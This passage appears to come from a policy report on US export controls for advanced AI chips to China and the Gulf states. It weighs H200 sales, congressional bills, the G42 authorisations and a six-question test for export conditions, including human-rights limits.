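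The claim that American chip sales slow Huawei is doubtful for now because Huawei cannot make enough Ascend chips to meet demand at home. A Chinese company that buys an Nvidia H200 therefore doesn't leave an Ascend unsold, and American sales mostly add to China's computing power. They also supply scarce high-bandwidth memory, already attached to the processor. The claim will become more plausible if Huawei overcomes its shortages, because Nvidia and Huawei would then compete for the same orders.

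The same reasoning largely applies to research funding. Sales to China brought Nvidia $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, more than its entire research budget of about $13 billion. But while other customers want more chips than Nvidia can make, it can sell the same factory output elsewhere, so a Chinese order adds little to the income that funds its research.

### How far a lack of chips limits Chinese AI

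Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

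These speakers have an interest in lower barriers, or in an excuse for coming second, but their accounts fit the production figures. They also suggest that a laboratory with few chips can still train one good model by choosing its experiments carefully, but will find it harder to run thousands of experiments, serve hundreds of millions of users and operate large teams of AI agents at the same time.

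DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, on only 2,048 H800 chips. Opponents of export controls see this as proof that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. But the H800 was a powerful chip that Nvidia had sold legally, so a gap in the controls also helped make V3 possible. American companies can also copy efficient methods and apply them to many more chips.

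The gap between the two countries' models is now small. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

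Nobody knows how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be without the export controls, so a three-month gap after four years doesn't prove that the policy has failed. China might be level or ahead, or it might be where it is now. Today's Chinese models also depend partly on chips that companies bought before the controls tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad, and American laboratories accuse Chinese ones of training on the outputs of American models. The short gap could therefore mean that the controls are useless, or that they have never been fully applied.

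The measurement also leaves out stronger models that American companies have not released, and comparing the best models ignores how many copies each country can run. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times the chips, that country could put ten times as many agents to work on research or cyberattacks.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the Chinese companies that received H200s in August with similar companies that did not, to see whether the first group trained larger models or cut its prices. They would also need to know how much computing power each company was renting, which few companies disclose.

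### Military use and Xinjiang

Opponents of the sales worry more about who will use the chips than about Nvidia's market share. FDD Action (2026) argues that American chips must never power AI for China's military and intelligence services. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls advanced chips the foundation on which future militaries will be built (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*). Dario Amodei also opposes the sales.

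Purchasing records are evidence against Huang's claim that China's military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a CSET report, identified 97 AI chips in public records of Chinese military purchases, nearly all of them designed by American companies. The records date from before the 2022 controls, and the military may be more careful now. But they show that Chinese officers have been willing to risk a cutoff when American chips were the best available.

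American chips have been used for repression in Xinjiang. In 2020 The New York Times reported that Intel and Nvidia chips powered a computing centre in Urumqi, the region's capital, which the authorities used to process surveillance footage. Both companies said they had not known of any misuse of their products. In 2019 Human Rights Watch had found that police in Xinjiang used a data system to flag people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the region might amount to crimes against humanity.

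Refusing to sell H200s would probably not end this surveillance, because the surveillance needs few chips and China makes enough of its own. The example is stronger evidence against describing such sales as good for freedom, and against relying on a supplier to know how a distant customer uses its product. The effect of refusal on military use depends on the task, since a drone needs only one small processor while training a leading model for planning or cyber operations takes thousands of large ones.

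### China's objection

Beijing considers the controls an abuse of power. In July 2026 Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He argued that markets and companies' choices created global supply chains, and that disrupting them arbitrarily serves no one.

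Some of this charge is hard to dismiss. Besides declining to sell its own goods, the United States claims authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology, and it presses Dutch and Japanese companies to give up Chinese customers. Chinese hospitals and universities lose access along with the army. The dependence argument even supports the charge, because the purpose of selling would be to keep China reliant on a product that Washington could later withhold.

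But China does much the same. In October 2025 it expanded its export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and claimed authority over some products made abroad. It also limits its own companies' purchases of the chips that its diplomats say should be freely traded. China's conduct doesn't answer the objection when it is made on behalf of a Chinese hospital, or of a Dutch company that has lost its customers. The harm to them is justified only if the danger of military use is serious enough to outweigh it.

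### The AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act

Congress has been less willing than Trump to sell AI chips to China. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act 11 days after the H200 announcement. The bill would subject any chip at least as capable as the H20 to congressional oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

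Mast offered a fuller text for the annual defence bill in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It divides chips into two classes and would require BIS to refuse every licence to send China a "restricted" chip, meaning one with a TPP of 21,000 or more. The limit falls to 4,800 for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, which would stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under 21,000.

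The H200 and H20 would be "covered" chips. BIS could still license them, but it would have to send Congress each application at least 30 days before approving it and certify that the buyer does not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations. Officials might struggle to certify this honestly for any large Chinese technology company. Congress could also block a licence with a joint resolution, though the president could veto it. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never stopped a sale this way.

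The June text would cancel existing licences for China and suspend new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for the AI race. In that strategy, officials would have to determine whether the dependence argument is correct and China would put less effort into making its own chips if it could buy American ones.

One provision would affect the Gulf by letting approved American companies send chips without a licence to countries outside Group D:5, as long as the companies kept ownership and control of the chips. Microsoft could then supply its own data centre in Riyadh without a licence, while Humain would still have to apply for one.

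Negotiators later changed the terms. According to Faisal, the December compromise included a ban on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, a 30-day review for other advanced chips, and language to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would give their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. An earlier version banned servicing restricted machines already in China, but the compromise version would allow it with American permission. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. The Act may matter more to the argument over chips than the H200 does, because Huawei's ability to replace Nvidia by 2030 depends on the machines its suppliers can buy and maintain.

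The turmoil at Nvidia helped the bills. Huang resigned as chief executive in November and returned after 11 days (Betz, *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, 2026). John Moolenaar used the resignation to call for export controls in the defence bill (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA*, 2026). Hancock reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass the measures. In 2025 Nvidia had lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill.

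As of 9 December 2026, neither Act was law. The defence bill that contains them, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still had no bill number and needed final votes and Trump's signature. If it stalls, the question will return in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the administration's licences for them, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

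## What conditions would make such an export defensible?

Congress is close to banning sales of the best chips to China outright. The published proposals for the Gulf are milder, and most would allow sales if the buyer accepts certain terms. Those terms are mainly meant to protect American technology from China, and they do much less to protect Emiratis and Saudis from their own governments.

### What the proposals would require

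Before the Trump administration made its Gulf deals, the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, an American think tank, published *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (Dent and Rumley, 2024). The paper describes four policies: sell chips freely, require a licence but normally grant it, require a licence but normally refuse it unless the buyer meets set safeguards, or ban the sales. Dent and Rumley preferred the third. They thought a ban would protect the technology best but would damage relations with the Gulf states and almost certainly lead them to buy chips from China.

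Some of Dent and Rumley's conditions go well beyond guarding a data centre. Washington could require a buyer's government to screen Chinese investment in sensitive industries, or to limit its sovereign wealth funds' ties to China. Washington could keep using its influence because buyers need new chips every few years. Dent and Rumley would also let companies that meet American standards join a trusted list and skip licensing, subject to continuous vetting. In July 2026, BIS, the US export-control agency, created a similar list for the UAE, but the rule describes no continuing checks on the companies it names.

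Chavez, whose CSET study compared four Gulf deals, would judge buyers on their country's alignment with the United States, the intended use, the strength of local institutions and the size of the site. Close allies with the rule of law and good compliance records would get chips by default if they met basic safeguards, such as keeping out Chinese hardware and attesting to civilian use.

Chavez would give narrower access to countries without credible oversight. He suggests outside audits, monitoring of the machines while they run, direct contractual control and limited exposure to the most advanced models. If core risks to American technology and security remained, he would deny access until they were resolved.

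Chavez would write these terms into three kinds of document. An agreement between governments could cap the amount of computing power and say where it may go. Large or risky data centres would have to become validated end users, a status that gives American officials the right to audit and inspect them. Contracts between companies would govern daily operation. Validated status was voluntary when he wrote in October 2025, and no Gulf company appeared to have it, perhaps because the requirements were strict.

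The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, recommends in *America's AI Exports Program* that the US government favour cloud services run by American companies over hardware sales when the customer's country is not a close ally. The customer would then get computing power without owning the chips.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets no conditions yet. It opens a nine-month research project on which kinds of computing may go in which countries, and on what terms. Brookings notes that running a finished model near its users can make it respond faster, whereas training depends far less on location. Speed is therefore a poor reason to put a training cluster in Abu Dhabi. Brookings also notes that no agreement with a host government can guarantee that a data center will be safe from missiles. Google's charitable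 arm funds the project, and Google is on the UAE list.

Human rights are almost absent from these proposals. Chavez comes closest when he names mass surveillance as a use that might be unacceptable, but he describes it as a risk to American interests. A buyer could meet every condition Dent and Rumley recommend and still use the chips to read its critics' messages.

### Six questions about any deal

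With that gap filled, the proposals suggest six questions an outsider could ask.

1. **Who owns and operates the chips?** The terms should require an operator that the host government does not control and that can cut off a customer.
2. **Who may use them?** The terms should limit use by Chinese companies, including over a network.
3. **May developers store frontier model weights there?** The terms should either keep the most advanced models out or set a security standard for storing them.
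4. **Can anyone independent inspect?** An inspector who works for neither the buyer, the seller nor the two governments should be able to visit without notice and publish the main findings.
5. **What human-rights conduct do the terms bar?** They should name forbidden uses, such as tracking peaceful critics, and apply them to government customers.
6. **What triggers suspension?** The terms should say what misconduct would stop shipments or services, and who decides.

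A condition is met if the agreement's text or credible reporting shows that a binding term requires it. It is unmet if the terms are public and leave it out. If the terms are secret, the answer is unpublished. A company's promise is not enough, because the company can withdraw it.

### G42 in November 2025 and July 2026

| Condition | November 2025 authorisation | July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Independent operator | Unpublished | Unmet |
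| Limits on Chinese users | Met, according to Just Security | Unmet |
| Rules for model weights | Unpublished | Unmet |
| Independent inspection | Unpublished | Unmet |
| Human-rights limits | Unpublished | Unmet |
| Suspension for misconduct | Unpublished | Unmet |

The Commerce Department has not published the November 2025 terms, though they may have been strict. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people who discussed the approvals declined to give details of the security conditions. G42 said the approval would speed up Stargate UAE, which it is building for OpenAI. An American company may therefore operate some of the chips, but the public cannot tell whether the licence requires this.

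The July rule meets none of the six conditions, because none of them appear in its public text. G42 may run the chips itself. If G42 becomes an American company, the answer on the first condition could change, depending on who ends up in control. The answer on the second has already changed, because BIS's November 2026 rule restored a limit on Chinese customers above a certain amount of computing power.

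BIS's inspection officer in the UAE works for one of the governments that made the deal. The Federal Register text also leaves the address column blank for G42 and Core42, so outsiders cannot use it to find the buildings where the chips may go. BIS can review both companies at the April 2027 deadline, but the rule lists no misconduct that would end their approval sooner.

Because the answers are unpublished, outsiders can't judge how much Washington gave up in July. If the November licence let inspectors into G42's buildings without notice and barred the police from using the chips, the July rule was a large retreat. If the licence required only a periodic report, the main change was that G42 could buy more. Outsiders also can't judge whether G42 kept to the November terms or whether its record justified dropping the licence.

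Officials have good reason to keep the details of guards and networks secret, but it is harder to see why they should conceal whether an inspector exists or whether the terms allow police use. Dent and Rumley proposed a declassified fact sheet of security standards, which could include answers to all six questions without making theft easier.

G42 says it will run American chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", developed under the guidance of both governments, with screened staff, access controls and continuous logs. It also plans to verify the chips' location and track their use cryptographically, down to individual tokens. These measures could help an auditor a great deal, but G42 names no independent inspector and mentions no human-rights limits. Detailed records of what customers do could also be useful to a security service, so an auditor would need to know who can read them.

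Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 includes limits on Chinese customers and financial penalties, which shows that stricter terms are possible. Chavez adds that a joint compliance committee is supposed to meet every quarter. But the committee is made up of the two companies, so it isn't independent. Neither company has announced any human-rights terms.

### The same test in France

MGX, the Abu Dhabi state investor, has also put money into a Paris data centre anchored by the French developer Mistral. American suppliers need no licence to ship Blackwell chips to France, so Washington cannot attach conditions through one. The limit on large Chinese customers still applies. The site meets two of the six conditions if Mistral or another private company operates it. That is better than G42 did under the July rule, but could be worse than G42 did under the November licence.

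The export terms give little reason to trust Abu Dhabi more than Paris, because French institutions provide some of the protection those terms lack. France's data-protection regulator can inspect how a company handles personal data, its courts can order an operator to stop, and journalists can publish what employees tell them. The European Union's AI Act also bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring by governments, although it exempts national security.

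The six questions mainly separate good contracts from bad ones. To separate regimes as well, an outsider has to ask who in the country would enforce each condition if the seller stopped doing so. Several institutions could in France, but probably none would in Abu Dhabi, where the ruling family controls both the government and G42. A contract there therefore has to provide more of the protection itself, and the same terms would protect a resident of the UAE less than a resident of France.

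American rules do not follow this logic. A supplier now needs a licence to send the best chips to Brazil, a democracy, but not to the Emirati armed forces. Chavez would favour countries with strong legal institutions, largely because they comply more predictably. Many democracies would benefit, but democracy would not be the criterion.

Washington can sometimes enforce terms through the operator instead of a licence. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Richardson, Yi and colleagues, covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and puts the share operated by American companies at 48 per cent. American law can reach those companies wherever their data centres are. This helps with the first question and may help with the second, but it gives local residents no rights of their own.

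### Would strict conditions drive buyers away?

Dent and Rumley warned that some Gulf states might see strict terms as infringing on their sovereignty and turn to other suppliers. Chavez also worries about delay, because Chinese companies do not wait for American officials to finish a review.

The UAE has accepted extensive conditions before. Before G42 received its first advanced Nvidia chips in 2024, the country built new data centres with Western hardware, removed parts with ties to China from older ones and barred Chinese nationals from the new sites. It then hired American government contractors to inspect the defences. Any threat to switch to Chinese chips is also weak while Huawei cannot meet demand in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that access to chips gave Washington leverage to draw Gulf states closer to American technology. *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), published in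 War on the Rocks, argued that tying computing capacity to safeguards could align these states with American security preferences.

But those concessions were about China and security. No comparable evidence suggests that Abu Dhabi would let an inspector ask what its police do with a data centre. It might well refuse, though that would not prove bad intent, since few governments would welcome a foreign inspector into their police systems. The seller could instead insist on a contract that bars police and intelligence agencies from using the data centre. Auditors would find it easier to check for a forbidden customer than to judge everything a permitted one does, although an agency could still get access through another government account.

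If the buyer refused that too, the exporter would have to give up either the sale or the condition. Without the sale, the buyer would probably have to wait or build less until Chinese suppliers have more chips to spare. That would hurt the buyer's hospitals and companies, so the conditions should be no broader than the danger requires.

### Could Washington waive the conditions?

The July rule is good evidence for this objection. The Commerce Department let G42 buy chips without a licence less than eight months after announcing "rigorous" requirements. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gave much the same reasons as the rule and added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States. It did not report how well G42 had complied with the November conditions.

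The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) noted that BIS had granted G42 this access even as the agency's chief called enforcement understaffed.

The Emirati payments to the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm made the decision harder to trust. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Even if the payments did not influence the decision, an agency that keeps its conditions secret cannot easily show that it dropped them for good reasons.

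Some conditions are harder to waive than others. A contract between companies does not depend on an export licence, so Microsoft's agreement with G42 presumably survived the July rule. Congress could also set minimum terms by law. Dent and Rumley suggest copying the system for foreign arms sales, in which congressional committees learn of a proposed sale early and can raise objections. Administrations have historically respected committee holds on arms sales, so this informal stage may restrain them more than a later vote that the president can veto.

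Congress could also create a special inspector general for these deals, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Such an office could demand records from Nvidia or Microsoft more easily than from G42. Enforcement also costs money. The American Security Project, a think tank, urged Congress to approve or come close to the Commerce Department's request to raise the budget of its Bureau of Industry and Security from $171 million to $303 million for fiscal 2026.

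The next opportunity is the April 2027 deadline, when BIS could make published answers to the six questions a condition of renewing G42's approval. BIS would have less leverage over chips G42 had already received by then, but G42 would still want the next generation of chips.

### Do conditions make a government look better than it is?

Recipients and their business partners can use an export licence as publicity. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, described the November approval as reflecting the "confidence" behind the two countries' collaboration. The Edge Singapore reported that, after the July rule, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of Cerebras, an American chipmaker that works with G42, praised a policy that keeps "those who support our values" in the American technology ecosystem. But the public reasons for both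 decisions concerned security, investment and alliance, and did not address whether Emiratis can criticise their rulers.

Vague human-rights conditions could make such an export less defensible. A ministry that had signed a promise to use AI responsibly could cite it to critics. The exporter would also have a reason to defend the ministry, because admitting a breach would endanger the contract.

Publishing failures as well as successes would make such an export more defensible. An official notice that G42's chips were secure against diversion, but that no limits on police use applied, would be hard to present as praise for Emirati freedom and would discourage exporters from calling the sale democratic. But governments rarely embarrass their partners in public, so someone outside both governments would have to write the notice.

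### The case for refusing some buyers

Some people argue that exporters should refuse certain buyers, whatever those buyers promise. This argument is strongest for security agencies with a record of persecuting peaceful critics. A condition only works if someone can detect a breach and act on it. Outsiders would have almost no way to check whether a ministry with a few hundred chips in its own building was keeping its promises.

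China could probably supply enough chips for the same surveillance, so refusing the sale might protect nobody. But the UN principles on business and human rights make no exception for sales that a competitor would make instead. Someone who accepts those principles can refuse the sale without claiming that refusal will stop the surveillance.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes a different argument for keeping the largest data centres out of autocracies. It argues that democracies should build the infrastructure on which the future balance of power may depend. It also warns that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, so an AI race they led would carry a greater risk of catastrophic accidents. Two of its three authors also wrote the Just Security criticism of the July rule, so the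 two analyses aren't independent.

In the paper's financial model, a data centre's returns depend more on how soon it gets electricity than on energy prices or tax incentives. A democracy that connected sites faster could therefore attract projects that might otherwise go to Abu Dhabi. Democracies would then lose less by refusing the export, but only if local voters accept the buildings. Brookings notes that training can happen far from a model's users, so a democracy could host it while the Gulf still had smaller data centres for running finished models.

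Refusing to export to a whole country is harder to defend. It would deny service to both an Emirati clinic and the interior ministry, and most of the people affected would have had no part in the government's abuses. An American company could serve the clinic from a modest data centre with no police customers and no frontier model weights on site. The company would still need an independent inspector, and it would have to be willing to close any ministry account the inspector found.
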